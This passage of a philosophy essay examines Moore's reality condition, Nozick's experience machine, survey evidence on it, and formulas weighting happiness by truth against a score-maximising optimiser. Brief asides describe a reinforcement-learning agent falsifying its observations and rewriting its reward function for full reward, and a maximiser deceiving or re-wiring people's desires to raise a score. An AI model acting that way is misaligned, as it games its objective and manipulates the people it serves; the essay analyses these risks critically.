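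In Moore's last case, a worthy person exists, and somebody loves qualities exactly like that person's, but not the very ones that exist. For example, a man might hallucinate a generous and witty companion while, by coincidence, a woman just like her lives in the next town. He is right that the world contains such a person, but Moore still thinks that his love is less satisfactory than love for the real person.

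This case shows that Moore's condition requires more than a match between experience and world. The man's experience matches the woman perfectly, but it is not an experience of her. On the causal version in the Stanford entry, the condition is not met because the woman has no part in causing what he experiences. In Moore's own terms, the man lacks the knowledge that the person he loves is the one who exists, and that knowledge can also add value.

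The case of the hallucinating man is unexpected in Moore, whose account of love otherwise has little to do with individuals. Moore treats love as admiration for good qualities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that lovers would then have reason to replace the person they love whenever they met someone slightly more admirable. Moore can consistently accept this and still say that the hallucinating man is missing something, because Moore's account requires love to be for a real individual but doesn't require it to stay with the same one.

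### A doctrine about value, not happiness

Moore's condition is a claim about how good states of affairs are, and he did not present it as a correction to theories of happiness. Hurka argues that no philosopher in the line from Henry Sidgwick to W. D. Ross, which includes Moore, used the modern concept of well-being. When these philosophers wrote of a person's good, they often meant whatever in that person's life is simply good.

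Even with this meaning, the condition doesn't straightforwardly imply that the deluded person has less good in his life. On Moore's view, the 20 extra points belong to a whole made up of the person's state of mind and the landscape. The landscape isn't part of anyone's mind, and it is at least unclear whether it is part of anyone's life.

Moore also thought that pleasure by itself has at most a little value, though pain is a great evil. The 10 points in the example are for appreciating something beautiful, and the pleasure alone would be worth few of them. A hedonist could amend hedonism by borrowing Moore's idea and giving more weight to pleasures whose objects are real. Pleasure in real but ugly things would then get the extra weight too, whereas Moore would give it nothing because it involves an error of taste.

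The condition is a matter of degree. Moore counts the deluded person's enjoyment as a great good with something subtracted, whereas a strict requirement would give it no value. On his view, a universe containing only the eternally deluded person is therefore better than an empty one.

*Ethics* adds little to the argument about illusion. The passage that the Stanford entry cites for comparison is about kinds of pleasure, and nobody in its example is under an illusion. Moore writes there that opponents of hedonism would choose a world of men over a world of pigs, even if the pigs had at least as much pleasure.

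According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore may also have come to regard knowledge as good in itself by the time of the later book. If knowing that the landscape exists were worth 5 on its own, organic unity would account for only 15 of the 20 points. The real landscape would still total 31, so the reality condition would still hold.

### Relying on intuition

Moore holds that once the question about the deluded universe is clear, "the sole decision must rest with our reflective judgment upon it". He does not derive his judgement from anything else, so he has no further argument to offer a reader who finds the two universes equally good, leaving aside the value of the objects in one of them.

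The economist John Maynard Keynes belonged to Moore's circle at Cambridge. In his 1938 memoir *My Early Beliefs*, excerpted on the website Wittgenstein's Logic of Language, he recalls that the group thought it useless to argue about which states of mind were good. Whoever could speak with "the greatest appearance of clear, undoubting conviction" won such disagreements. In Keynes's account, Moore was a master of this method and would greet a remark with a gasp of incredulity.

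Moore's defenders can reasonably answer the general complaint about intuition. Moore called a judgement "intuitive" only to mean that we do not infer it from others, and he denied that such judgements are infallible. Hurka adds that even philosophers who test moral beliefs by how well they fit together must give some of them initial credibility. Hedonists do this too when they start from the judgement that only pleasure is good. Moore also does more than announce a conclusion, since he separates the usefulness of true belief from the value of its object. This distinction can settle some disagreements, because people who seem to disagree about illusion may be answering different questions.

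But Moore expected too much from this clarification. He claims that once we understand the question, the main outlines of the right answer are so obvious that they risk seeming a platitude, yet some of his own examples are not obvious. Hurka thinks it naive to rank admiration of a natural scene above admiration of a painting of it, as if people who could see the water lilies at Giverny had no reason to look at Monet's paintings of them. Moore can reply that the comparison assumes equal beauty, and that a painting is a real object with beauties of its own. But then we learn little about actual paintings from the comparison, and readers have less experience to draw on when they judge it.

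Weijers's freebie problem also applies to the eternal illusion. The person enjoys himself equally in both universes, so even a slight suspicion that truth matters is enough reason to prefer the one without the delusion. But Moore asks for more than a preference. He holds that the deluded universe is *greatly* inferior, and a slight suspicion would not justify that judgment.

Moore has a harder test, in which people must give up some enjoyment in exchange for reality. They choose between the madman's bliss and our own condition, enjoying the lesser goods that really exist. Moore again reports only that most people would hesitate to prefer the madman's. This is decent evidence that reality counts for something, but it doesn't show that reality counts for twice as much as the enjoyment, as it does in the example with 10 and 20.

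### Where the extra value belongs

Readers who share Moore's judgements may still disagree about what has the extra value. Hurka illustrates the choice with two states that are each worth 5 alone and 15 together. In Moore's version, each state is still worth 5, and the whole has another 5 of its own. In the alternative, which Hurka calls the variability interpretation, one state's value rises from 5 to 10 because of its relation to the other. Hurka argues that the two versions can always be made to agree on totals.

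Moore had to choose the first version because he also believed that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic properties, the ones it has apart from its relations to other things. He made this belief explicit only in an essay of 1922. It implies that a state of mind can't gain intrinsic value from the existence of a landscape outside it.

This has the odd consequence that the deluded person's state of mind is as good as that of someone who has exactly the same experiences and beliefs but looks at a real landscape. The deluded person's state of mind is worth 6 when it exists alone. Because a part keeps the value that it has alone, the other person's identical state of mind is also worth 6. The landscape adds 1, so the whole must add 24 to reach the total of 31. That 24 is the 20 for true belief plus the 4 that false belief took away. Moore therefore has to say that the deluded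 person's universe is worse only because it lacks the landscape and the combination of the landscape with the state of mind.

Hurka thinks that Moore's restriction was a mistake, since it makes no difference to totals and sometimes gives the less natural explanation. It works well for punishment. Those who think wrongdoers deserve to suffer can say that the suffering is still bad, while the combination of wrongdoing and suffering is good as a whole, which fits the mixture of satisfaction and regret that seems appropriate. But it works badly for Parfit's case of someone who works to preserve Venice, which survives after their death because of what they did. Moore's version places the extra value in a whole that includes the person's work, the later city and the causal link between them, but most people who think the city's survival adds value would say that it made the person's life and work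 better.

The deluded person seems more like the preserver of Venice than like the wrongdoer. People who pity him think that something is wrong with his enjoyment or his life, not that the universe lacks a valuable combination. On the variability interpretation they can say so directly, because his enjoyment is worth 6 and the same enjoyment would have been worth 30 if the landscape had been there.

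## The experience machine and whether the judgement against illusion holds up

Moore asked readers to compare two universes. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, instead asked whether they would plug into a machine that could give them any experience they liked. Neuropsychologists stimulate your brain while you float in a tank. You choose two years of experiences from a large library, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, then come out briefly to choose the next two years. While you are in the tank, you don't know you are there. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside.

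Nozick gave three reasons for refusing to enter the machine. We want to do things, not only experience doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly, because he has no definite character. We also want contact with something deeper than a world people have made, and the machine can only simulate such contact.

Only the last reason resembles Moore's condition that the object of an enjoyment be real. The other two are about action and character, so a reader could refuse the machine without caring whether the things experienced in it exist. Nozick tried to separate these reasons by imagining more machines. A transformation machine would make you brave and witty, and a result machine would produce any result in the world that you would have produced yourself. Nozick thought we would still decline to use them, perhaps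 because we want to live our own lives in contact with reality, which no machine can do for us.

Nozick's case differs from Moore's in two other ways. Moore's deluded person never chose the illusion, whereas Nozick's readers would have to choose it knowingly and give up the lives they already have. Nozick also asked what matters to us about our own lives, which is much closer to a question about welfare than Moore's question of which universe was better. Most philosophers have used the machine as an argument about welfare. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) lists more than two dozen works that treat it as a decisive refutation of hedonism or of all mental-state theories.

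### Three questions about the machine

People who discuss the experience machine often treat three questions as one: whether you would plug in, whether you should, and whether a plugged-in life is worse for the person who lives it.

A nurse with two small children would refuse to plug in because the tank frightens her, and she should refuse because the children need her. A hedonist can accept both statements and still hold that life in the tank would be wonderful for her. A man in constant, untreatable pain would plug in to escape it, and he probably should, even if contact with reality is one of the things that make a life go well. Whether people would plug in and whether they should depend on fear, duty and desperation as well as on welfare. A theory of welfare ranks lives by how well they go for the people who live them, so the only question that tests it is whether life in the tank would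 be better for the person living it.

In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick came closer to asking the third question. In this version, a person plugs into the machine for life, and readers must decide whether this would be "the very best life, or tie for being best". A hedonist must say yes if no other life contains more pleasure. If a real life with the same pleasure would be even slightly better for the person, hedonism is false.

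Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* (2000) argues that Nozick gets from the first question to the third by using "matter" in two senses. Whatever we care about matters to us, but it doesn't follow that our welfare depends on it. Silverstein's counterexample resembles Parfit's addictive injection, except that nearly everyone is addicted to cigarettes that give no pleasure. Even a desire that almost everyone shares can be poor evidence of what is good for them.

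Nozick's 1989 version partly answers this by holding that we want reality because it is valuable, rather than the reverse. Our desire for reality is then evidence of its value, though fallible evidence. *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls 2018) sets out the resulting argument as an inference to the best explanation. Most reasonable people prefer reality even when told to ignore their responsibilities, and the best explanation is that reality matters to them in its own right. The argument loses its force if something else explains the preference better.

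Philosophers who refuse to enter the experience machine are mostly answering the first question. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 13 per cent of 1,642 respondents said or leaned towards saying that they would enter, and 77 per cent that they would not (*Survey Results*). In *Editors' thoughts*, the survey's editors, Bourget and Chalmers, write that perhaps they should have asked whether it is rational to enter.

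### What people choose

Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse the machine because they prefer whatever life they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias. In a 2010 experiment described in The Chronicle of Higher Education, he therefore reversed the choice. He asked undergraduates to imagine a visitor telling them that their whole lives so far had been a computer program, and then to decide whether to unplug. He told one group nothing about their real lives, a second group that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

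Weijers surveyed four classes of first-year students, giving each student one of seven scenarios. One was Nozick's. Weijers designed another to be relatively free of bias. In it, a stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences there. Boris must now choose permanently between the machine and reality, and the students had to say which choice would be best for him, ignoring everyone else.

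*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) describes a later online survey that asked people what would be best for themselves if a machine offered them a vastly more enjoyable life without health problems. For a second group, the scenario added that their family and friends had all moved into machines of their own.

| Survey | Situation | Respondents | Preferred the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
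| De Brigard | Already in a machine, real life not described | 24 | 46% |
| De Brigard | Already in a machine, real life in prison | 24 | 87% |
| De Brigard | Already in a machine, real life as a rich artist | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers, students | Nozick's 1974 case | 79 | 16% |
| Weijers, students | Boris | about 80 | 55% |
| Weijers, online | Own life | 140 | 42% |
| Weijers, online | Own life, family and friends already in machines | 101 | 68% |

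De Brigard concluded that people value the status quo whether or not it is real, but his results are less dramatic than some summaries of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that only 13 per cent chose reality, without mentioning that these students would have gone to prison. Among the 24 students told nothing about their real lives, 54 per cent chose reality, which is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 35 to 72 per cent. Unplugging would also have meant losing everyone the students knew, as the philosopher Basil Smith objected in 2011, so attachment to people may explain some of the apparent preference for the status quo.

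The student survey separates these influences better. Support for the machine rises by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's case and Boris's. Weijers attributes 16 of these points to removing distractions from Nozick's story, 12 to making the choice on behalf of a stranger, and 12 to splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality. The split is the change aimed most directly at status quo bias. In an earlier version of the survey, in 2011, 75 of 124 students favoured the machine with the split and 45 of 93 without it, again a difference of about 12 points. But students also read that Boris had nearly all his worst experiences in reality, which is a good reason to choose the machine, so the split's 12 points may not all be due to bias.

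The 55 per cent also gives hedonism little support. If hedonism were true and people judged welfare accurately, almost everybody would choose the more enjoyable life for Boris. In a sample of about 80, 55 per cent isn't a clear majority. Weijers concludes only that this scenario gives no strong evidence for or against mental-state theories.

In the online survey, support for the machine rose by 26 points when family and friends had already entered machines. Many respondents seem to value reality largely because particular people are in it. This fits Moore's emphasis on affection for actual people better than it fits a general wish for contact with reality.

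People also seem to mind pleasure that doesn't suit its object less than they mind false perception. Hindriks and Douven (2018), as summarised by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that 29 per cent of people would accept an experience machine and 53 per cent an experience pill. Somebody who takes the pill feels much better but still sees the world as it is. In Moore's terms, the pill leaves awareness alone and affects only whether the emotion suits its object. The pill and the machine therefore differ in more than how strange the technology is.

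The lowest figure comes from a 2021 study by Inglis at a Chinese university, in which 5.3 per cent of participants thought that we should aim for a future where every sentient being is plugged into a machine that produces pure pleasure. Inglis takes this as evidence against hedonism about welfare. But the question is about the future of the whole world, so it is closer to Moore's than to Nozick's, and the machine provides no simulated life. Participants may have found the prospect boring or disgusting.

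### Hedonist explanations of the refusal

Hedonists complain that people do not imagine the machine as Nozick describes it. Of the 66 students who turned down Nozick's offer, Weijers judged that 34 per cent had resisted the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine would malfunction, and that 10 per cent had embellished it, for example by finding the machine scary. Discarding all these answers leaves about 37 refusals and 13 acceptances, so roughly three quarters of the remaining students still prefer reality. Failures of imagination don't explain the majority, unless many students gave reasons other than their real ones.

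Philosophers also often fail to follow the instructions. In Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2018), imaginative failures affected 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of the laypeople who did. Löhr also notes that some people who reject the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter it permanently, so they evidently answer the first and second questions differently.

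Silverstein offers an explanation that applies even to careful readers. We judge lives by several standards at once, and welfare is only one of them. Nozick removed one distraction by letting everybody plug in, so that nobody has a duty to stay outside. But no such adjustment can remove the sense that life in a tank is ugly or unworthy of a human being. Readers may reject the machine on those grounds and mistake their verdict for one about welfare. The philosopher James Griffin insists that he prefers reality because it would make his life better for him. Silverstein replies that it is hard for anyone to tell which standard an intuition comes from.

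Silverstein's other explanation is about where our desires come from, and draws on the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. When acting on a desire makes us happy, the desire grows stronger. A student may take up philosophy because she enjoys it and gradually come to want it for its own sake, so that she would carry on for a while even if the enjoyment stopped. Henry Sidgwick observed that people who pursue only their own pleasure tend to get less of it, a problem known as the paradox of hedonism. Experience therefore weakens the desire for pleasure alone and strengthens desires for other things.

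The desire for reality would develop in the same way. Deception nearly always ends in suffering, so we learn to hate it. The machine is an exception, because in it deception never hurts and we can successfully pursue happiness directly. Our aversion to the machine would then be a useful habit applied to a case it does not suit. Silverstein even argues that this supports hedonism, because if all our desires can be traced back to happiness, the best explanation is that only happiness is good for us. Roger Crisp, another hedonist, similarly suggests that people may prize accomplishment because their distant ancestors esteemed it unreflectively.

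The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Silverstein's argument requires psychological hedonism, the view that pleasure is all that motivates us, and that people who refuse the machine are counterexamples to that view. The objection fails because Silverstein is making a claim about where desires come from, and explicitly allows that we come to want things other than pleasure for their own sake.

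A better objection is that the origin of a desire doesn't settle the value of its object. A child may learn to read to win stickers and end up loving books, but that doesn't make books good only as a means to stickers. The link between desire and happiness also has another explanation. If friendship and knowledge are good for us, and we tend to enjoy what is good for us, then happiness will reinforce our desires for them in the way Silverstein describes. Nozick writes of wanting a life "that happiness is a fitting response to", which treats happiness as a response to value the life already has.

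So the argument about origins does not establish hedonism, but it gives us some reason to trust our aversion less. It also implies that people who have benefited from illusions should come to object to them less, since Silverstein accepts that a desire fades if acting on it repeatedly makes us unhappy. The evidence on this is limited. In the online survey, people who were interested in virtual reality or had recently felt depressed were more likely to accept the machine, but Weijers tested many traits and did not correct for the number of tests. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, whose users find meaning in simulated experiences. However, Second Life's users know that the world is virtual, and the friends they make there are other people.

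### Two lives that feel the same

Critics of hedonism can avoid most of these difficulties by asking us to judge lives rather than choose whether to enter the machine. Nozick did this in 1989 with a life much like that of Kagan's deceived businessman, and thought we would not wish such a life for our children. Crisp (2006) and Eden Lin (2016) compare a rich, successful life with one that feels exactly the same but takes place in a machine. Nobody has to leave home, trust a machine or abandon a family, and the two lives differ only in their relation to reality.

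Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, tested a comparison of this kind on 81 people recruited online. In Rowland's rewritten version of the story, Boris had enjoyed both halves of his life equally and would be just as happy in the machine as in real life. Seventy-three people, or 90 per cent, said the real life would be best for him. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or believed the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

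Rowland did not let participants answer that the lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should say. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this mistake severely undermines the study. But participants had to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. As Rowland also argues, indifferent people would have split roughly evenly between the two boxes, but hardly anybody chose the machine on purpose.

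Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend hedonism, suspect that morality distorts even these comparisons, since the real life contributes something to the world and the simulated one does not. We can test this with two hermits who never affect anyone and spend their days enjoying the view of a valley. One valley is real and the other is a perfect projection. Many people may still think the first hermit has the better life, but probably with less conviction than they have about the businessman. If so, moral considerations do account for part of the usual judgement.

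Weijers's freebie problem, that it is sensible to choose the real life whenever you give up nothing by doing so, also applies to Rowland's result. For this reason, Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, a doctoral thesis that Weijers supervised, concludes that the comparisons of identical lives do not prove hedonism false any more than the original machine did. But the surveys are stronger together than separately. Rowland points out that people may hold that reality is good for us while giving pleasure more weight. Suppose Boris would get 10 points of pleasure in reality and reality itself is worth another 10, so that the real life is worth 20. It is better than a machine life with 10 points of pleasure and worse than one with 25. Somebody with these values would choose reality in Rowland's survey and the machine in Weijers's without being a hedonist.

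In Weijers's surveys, 45 per cent of those who judged Boris's case and 58 per cent of the first online group chose reality, even though this meant turning down a far more enjoyable life. On the figures above, the machine offers 15 extra points of pleasure. Someone who thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that reality matters would have to value it at more than 300 points, if it does matter, for the sacrifice to be worthwhile. A slight doubt about hedonism is therefore not a plausible explanation of so many refusals.

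Hedonists can still appeal to the idea that made their view attractive in the first place. Bramble, in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, calls it the experience requirement, the principle that nothing can benefit or harm someone unless it affects what their experience is like. People who find this obvious will explain away survey answers that conflict with it, and they may be right to, since popular opinion doesn't determine whether a theory of welfare is true. But the requirement is itself an intuition, and the identical lives put it in doubt. A hedonist who dismisses the judgement about those lives needs an independent reason to trust the requirement more.

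Premise 4, that a life improved only by changing the appearance is not the best life, is therefore more likely to be true than not. It requires only that reality be worth something, and most people judge that it is, including many who would give up a lot for it. The evidence gives much less support to the stronger view that no amount of pleasure can make up for an illusion, since around half of the respondents accept the exchange when the pleasure is great enough. Anna's delusion left her 4 points better off and mending her friendship left her 2 points better off, so the friendship's being real would have to add more than 2 points for mending it to be the better outcome. We can't determine whether it adds that much from these surveys, because they don't measure how much reality is worth.

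## Three forms a reality condition can take, and how each fares against a maximiser

Counting 3 extra points for a real friendship would make mending it Anna's better choice. But a maximiser could then look for a more pleasant delusion, and one that raised her score by 7 points instead of 5 would again beat mending the friendship. Whether a reality condition prevents this depends on how it combines happiness with truth.

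Let h be the amount of happiness in a life. Let t be the extent to which the things the person is happy about are real, from 0 if none of them are to 1 if they all are. There are three simple ways to turn h and t into a score, W:

- A bonus adds up to c points for truth, so W = h + c·t.
- A discount multiplies false happiness by a fraction k, so W = h if t = 1 and W = k·h if t = 0.
- A strict requirement counts happiness only if its object is real, so W = h if t = 1 and W = 0 otherwise.

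Moore's view is closest to the bonus, because Moore counts the deluded person's enjoyment as a great good and adds value when the object is real. The formula is cruder, though, because it gives c points to a bored tourist who knows the mountains are real but doesn't enjoy them, whereas Moore thinks true belief adds much value only when the person enjoys the object.

In *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004), the philosopher Fred Feldman worked out a version of the discount called truth-adjusted hedonism. He treats pleasure as an attitude that people take towards states of affairs. Unlike a tingle in the foot, such an attitude is about something that can be true or false. If a man is pleased that his wife loves him but she doesn't, truth-adjusted hedonism gives his pleasure less weight.

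Feldman offered this theory to critics of hedonism without adopting it. According to a review of *Pleasure and the Good Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Feldman thinks that people who object to false pleasures are looking at the deceived life from outside instead of imagining what it is like to live it. Hedonists already count any distress the deception causes the deceived person, and Feldman sees nothing else to adjust for. This reply assumes that only what disturbs a person can make their life worse, which the critics deny.

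Views that make happiness or welfare factive impose a strict requirement. A state is factive if you can be in it only when its object is real. Knowledge is factive because you can't know that a friend is fond of you if she isn't. On a factive view of happiness, the deceived businessman felt happy but was not. Desire theories that require actual satisfaction are strict too. Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, considers the further requirement that people must know their desire is satisfied to benefit from it.

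The bonus makes truth a second good alongside happiness. With a discount or a strict requirement, happiness is the only good, and truth determines how much of it counts. Fanciullo calls theories of this sort "hybrid", whether a further property such as truth is necessary for an enjoyment to contribute or only changes how much it contributes.

We can compare a true life containing 6 points of happiness with two delusions, one containing 10 points and the other 100. Let c = 5 and k = 0.1.

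| Life | Happiness alone | Bonus | Discount | Strict requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True life | 6 | 11 | 6 | 6 |
| Delusion | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Far happier delusion | 100 | 100 | 10 | 0 |

A maximiser of happiness alone would choose either delusion over the true life. All three reality conditions reverse that choice when the delusion contains 10 points of happiness, but only the strict requirement reverses it when the delusion contains 100.

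### How happy a delusion has to be

Suppose the best available true life contains r points of happiness and the best delusion contains d. With a bonus of c for the true life, the delusion scores higher if d is greater than r + c. With a discount that multiplies the delusion's happiness by k, it scores higher if d is greater than r/k. For the true life with 6 points, these thresholds are 11 and 60.

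A larger bonus or a steeper discount only raises the amount of happiness a delusion needs to win. If c is 1,000, a delusion with 1,007 points still wins. If k is 0.001, a delusion needs just over 6,000. If happiness in a delusion has no upper limit, some delusion will beat the true life under any fixed bonus or fixed discount with k above 0. To rule this out, either happiness has to be bounded or the requirement has to be strict.

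This needn't trouble someone who wants only an account of welfare. About half the people in Weijers's surveys chose an illusion when it was pleasant enough, and they may think a good theory should have a threshold. But it is a serious problem for anyone who wants a maximiser to optimise the score, because the maximiser will look for the delusions above the threshold.

If happiness has a ceiling of 10, a bonus of more than 4 or any k below 0.6 is enough to make the true life with 6 points score higher than the best delusion. A bonus of more than 10 does the same for every true life that isn't miserable. No discount can do this, because for any k above 0, a true life can have so little happiness that the best delusion still scores higher. With k = 0.1, for example, the best delusion scores 1, which is more than a true life with half a point.

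A person's happiness at any one moment probably has a ceiling, but the total can still grow if the delusion lasts longer. Suppose the true life contains 6 points of happiness a day and the delusion 10, which the discount reduces to 1. The delusion then comes out ahead if it lasts more than six times as long. The total is easier to bound for a reinforcement-learning agent. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, no history can be worth more than 10, so a bonus of more than 10 for an unfalsified history would outweigh any falsified one. But this works only if the bonus depends on the actual state of the world rather than on the agent's observations, which the agent can also falsify.

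Even the strict requirement protects only real lives that score above 0. If a man's real life scores −2 and a delusion scores 0, the maximiser will choose the delusion unless it can raise the score of his real life above 0. That may be the right choice for someone in untreatable pain. But the maximiser would also choose the delusion if it could relieve half of the man's real misery, because his real life would still score −1.

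### Small errors and partial truth

Taken literally, the strict requirement makes most good lives worthless, because hardly anyone is right about everything they are happy about. *Asymmetries and Ill-Being* (Mathison, 2018) includes the example of a runner who believes they came nineteenth in a race when they came twentieth. Suppose a woman with a happy marriage and forty years of satisfying work makes the same mistake, and takes some pleasure in her supposed nineteenth place. Her t is slightly below 1, so her life scores 0.

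One way to avoid this is to multiply her happiness by the share of her beliefs about her life that are true, so that W = h·t. If 99 per cent of them are true, she keeps 99 per cent of her score. But a delusion with 100 points of happiness still scores 7 when only 7 per cent of the beliefs in it are true, which beats the true life's 6.

The strict requirement works better when applied to each enjoyment separately. Suppose the deceived businessman gets 4 points of happiness from his wife's love, 3 from his children's, 2 from his firm and 1 from the respect of his town. If only the firm's success is real, his life scores 2. The runner loses only the pleasure she took in her nineteenth place. An immense false pleasure counts for nothing, no matter how many true beliefs the person also has.

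This requires us to say what each enjoyment is about, which can be difficult. Mathison imagines someone who enjoys playing the piano, but only because they believe they could have been a professional. If that belief is false, the pleasure still counts in full under a rule that requires only its immediate object to be real, because the playing is real. It counts for nothing under a rule that requires every belief supporting it to be true, and that rule would exclude a great many other pleasures too. The businessman's pride in his firm, for example, may depend on thinking that he built it for children who love him.

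If we excused false beliefs that the person had good reason to hold, the reality condition would no longer rule out experience machines. As Mathison points out, people inside one have every reason to believe what they experience.

Some happiness may not be about anything. The review of *Pleasure and the Good Life* argues against Feldman that psychologists and common sense both treat moods as often having no object, and that a person's usual mood is a large part of how well they feel. A reality condition can't be applied to a mood that has no object. If such moods count in full, a maximiser can raise the score with a drug that lifts people's moods without giving them false beliefs. If they don't count at all, then waking up cheerful on an ordinary morning doesn't count either.

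### Letting the person decide how much truth matters

The philosopher L. W. Sumner argued that no single discount rate is right for everybody. His *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) defends the view that welfare is authentic happiness. Happiness here means being satisfied with one's life, which involves both judging that it is going well and feeling good about it. It is authentic if the person is informed and autonomous.

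Mathison explains that being informed, in Sumner's sense, depends on how a person would react to the truth and doesn't require having only true beliefs. Suppose the deceived businessman rates his life at 10, but would rate it at 2 if he learned about his family. His welfare is then 2, even if he never learns. Another man in the same position might sincerely say that he wouldn't mind at all, and his welfare would be 10. In effect, each man sets his own k, which is 0.2 for the first and 1 for the second.

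Sumner rejects a general reality requirement because it would determine a person's welfare regardless of how that person views their own life. He was religious as a young man and later lost his faith, but he did not conclude that his believing years had been worse than they seemed. He holds that there is no correct reaction to discovering that one's happiness rested on a false belief, and asks who we are to dictate that the solace someone finds in a comforting fantasy "should count for nothing".

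Mathison points out an awkward consequence of this view. When the businessman learns the truth, his happiness falls from 10 to 2, but his welfare was already 2 and does not change. A bartender who heard his story could correctly tell him that he was no worse off than the day before. The problem also arises with good news. Tina comes fourth in an Olympic race and does not know that the three athletes ahead of her are about to be disqualified for doping. She would be overjoyed if she knew, so on Sumner's theory her welfare is already as high as a champion's, even though she is not yet as happy as one.

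Mathison suggests moving welfare only halfway towards what it would be if the person knew the truth. The deceived businessman would then have a welfare of 6, which would fall to 2 when he found out. The discovery would therefore harm him, but Tina would still gain a good deal from a victory she hasn't heard about.

The requirement of autonomy deals with people whose standards are not their own. Sumner takes examples from the economist Amartya Sen, such as a landless labourer who has learned to take pleasure in small mercies to make his life bearable. We shouldn't take the labourer's satisfaction at face value, but nobody knows what he would say if he had formed his standards freely. Sumner therefore holds that such a person's welfare is undefined. Mathison objects that this fails Sumner's own test for a complete theory, which must give everyone a level of welfare.

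Autonomy matters even more if a maximiser is pursuing authentic happiness. Without an autonomy requirement, the maximiser could deceive people and also make them indifferent to being deceived, which would raise their k to 1. It could do this gradually, through upbringing or entertainment, as well as by surgery. Sumner's theory therefore resists a maximiser only to the extent that it defines autonomy precisely. A value of "undefined" doesn't help, because a program that compares plans needs a number for each, and its designers would have to choose one.

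### False misery

Frank loves Jim and is seriously depressed because he wrongly believes that Jim does not love him. If false happiness is worth less than true happiness, Frank's false misery may seem less bad than true misery. Suppose his depression amounts to −6 points. The three formulas give it very different values.

| Frank's situation | Bonus | Discount | Strict requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
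| Jim does not love him | −1 | −6 | −6 |
| Jim loves him, but he doesn't know | −6 | −0.6 | 0 |

With a discount, Frank is almost all right, and with a strict requirement he is not badly off at all. With a bonus, he is worse off than if Jim really did not love him, though Moore isn't committed to this, since on his view the extra value belongs to enjoyment. On Sumner's theory, if it applies to unhappiness in the same way, Frank is doing well, because he would be overjoyed to learn the truth.

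Mathison thinks all these adjustments are mistaken and that Frank is exactly as badly off as if Jim did not love him. Romeo's grief is just as bad for him when Juliet is only asleep as it would be if she were dead. Crying at a film is no worse for someone if the story turns out to be true. Sumner himself accepts that physical pain in an experience machine is as bad as pain outside it. Feldman, however, reports having "no clear intuitions" about a businessman who is miserable because he wrongly thinks his family despises him.

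A maximiser's behaviour gives another reason to agree with Mathison. Suppose a widow's grief for her husband is worth −6. If misery based on a false belief counts for less, a maximiser could raise her score by convincing her that he is alive and has abandoned her. If this hurt her just as much as his death did, her score would still rise to −0.6 with the discount and to 0 with the strict requirement. Counting all misery in full removes this incentive.

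Something similar applies to autonomy. Mathison describes George, a cheerful man until he joined a cult whose leader taught him that life is wretched and the world is about to end. If unhappiness counts for less when indoctrination produces it, then George's misery is less bad for him because the cult indoctrinated him.

Treating happiness and misery differently also has problems. Sumner's reason for the information requirement is that we should assess the life a person actually has, not the one they believe they have, and Mathison notes that this reason ought to apply to bad lives as well as good ones. It can also lead to harsh assessments. Imagine someone whose whole life is a simulation containing 10 points of joy and 6 of misery. If false joy counts for nothing and false misery counts in full, her life is worth −6, which is worse than no life at all, though she might gladly live it again.

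### The desire machine

A reality condition does not limit what people may want, so a maximiser can meet it by changing people's desires to fit the world.

Desire theorists usually think the experience machine is a problem for hedonists and not for them, because most people's desires are not really satisfied inside it. *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism* (2017) argues that if the machine is a serious problem for hedonism, it is also one for desire theories. One of the paper's two objections closely resembles the familiar objection to hedonism, and the other is about whether desire theorists have reason to acquire a wish to enter the machine.

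Suppose a woman wants to write a great novel and will probably fail. If she could come to want only the *experience* of writing one, the machine could give her that. Her desire would then be satisfied, so she would not need a false belief that it was.

Forrester (2024), in *The Desire Machine*, imagines a device that does without the simulation. Minor neurosurgery causes you to desire everything that actually happens. You then go back to the real world, where nothing frustrates you any more. You also lose all motivation to change anything and sink into what Forrester calls "a pitiable lethargy". (An agent that rewrote its reward function so that every outcome earned full reward would be doing much the same thing.)

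A person who has used the desire machine is not deceived. Their desires are really satisfied and they know it, so t = 1. If the machine brings them 10 points of happiness, they score 15 with the bonus and 10 with either the discount or the strict requirement. The true life with 6 points scores 11 with the bonus and 6 with either of the others. All three reality conditions therefore favour the machine, as does a desire theory that requires actual satisfaction.

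Parfit's remedy for the addictive injection, counting only preferences about one's life as a whole, does not help either. Parfit's addict would rather not be an addict, but the desire machine makes people want everything that happens, including their having used the machine.

Forrester argues that desire theorists are drawn towards the machine by the way they have to assess changes of desire. If they assess a change by the person's earlier desires, nearly every change would look like a mistake, because people who stop wanting something usually stop pursuing it. We should all have kept our childhood ambitions. If they assess it by the person's later desires, someone choosing between wanting to go to Mars and wanting to take up woodworking should choose woodworking, because it is easier to achieve. By the same reasoning, the best desires to have are ones already satisfied.

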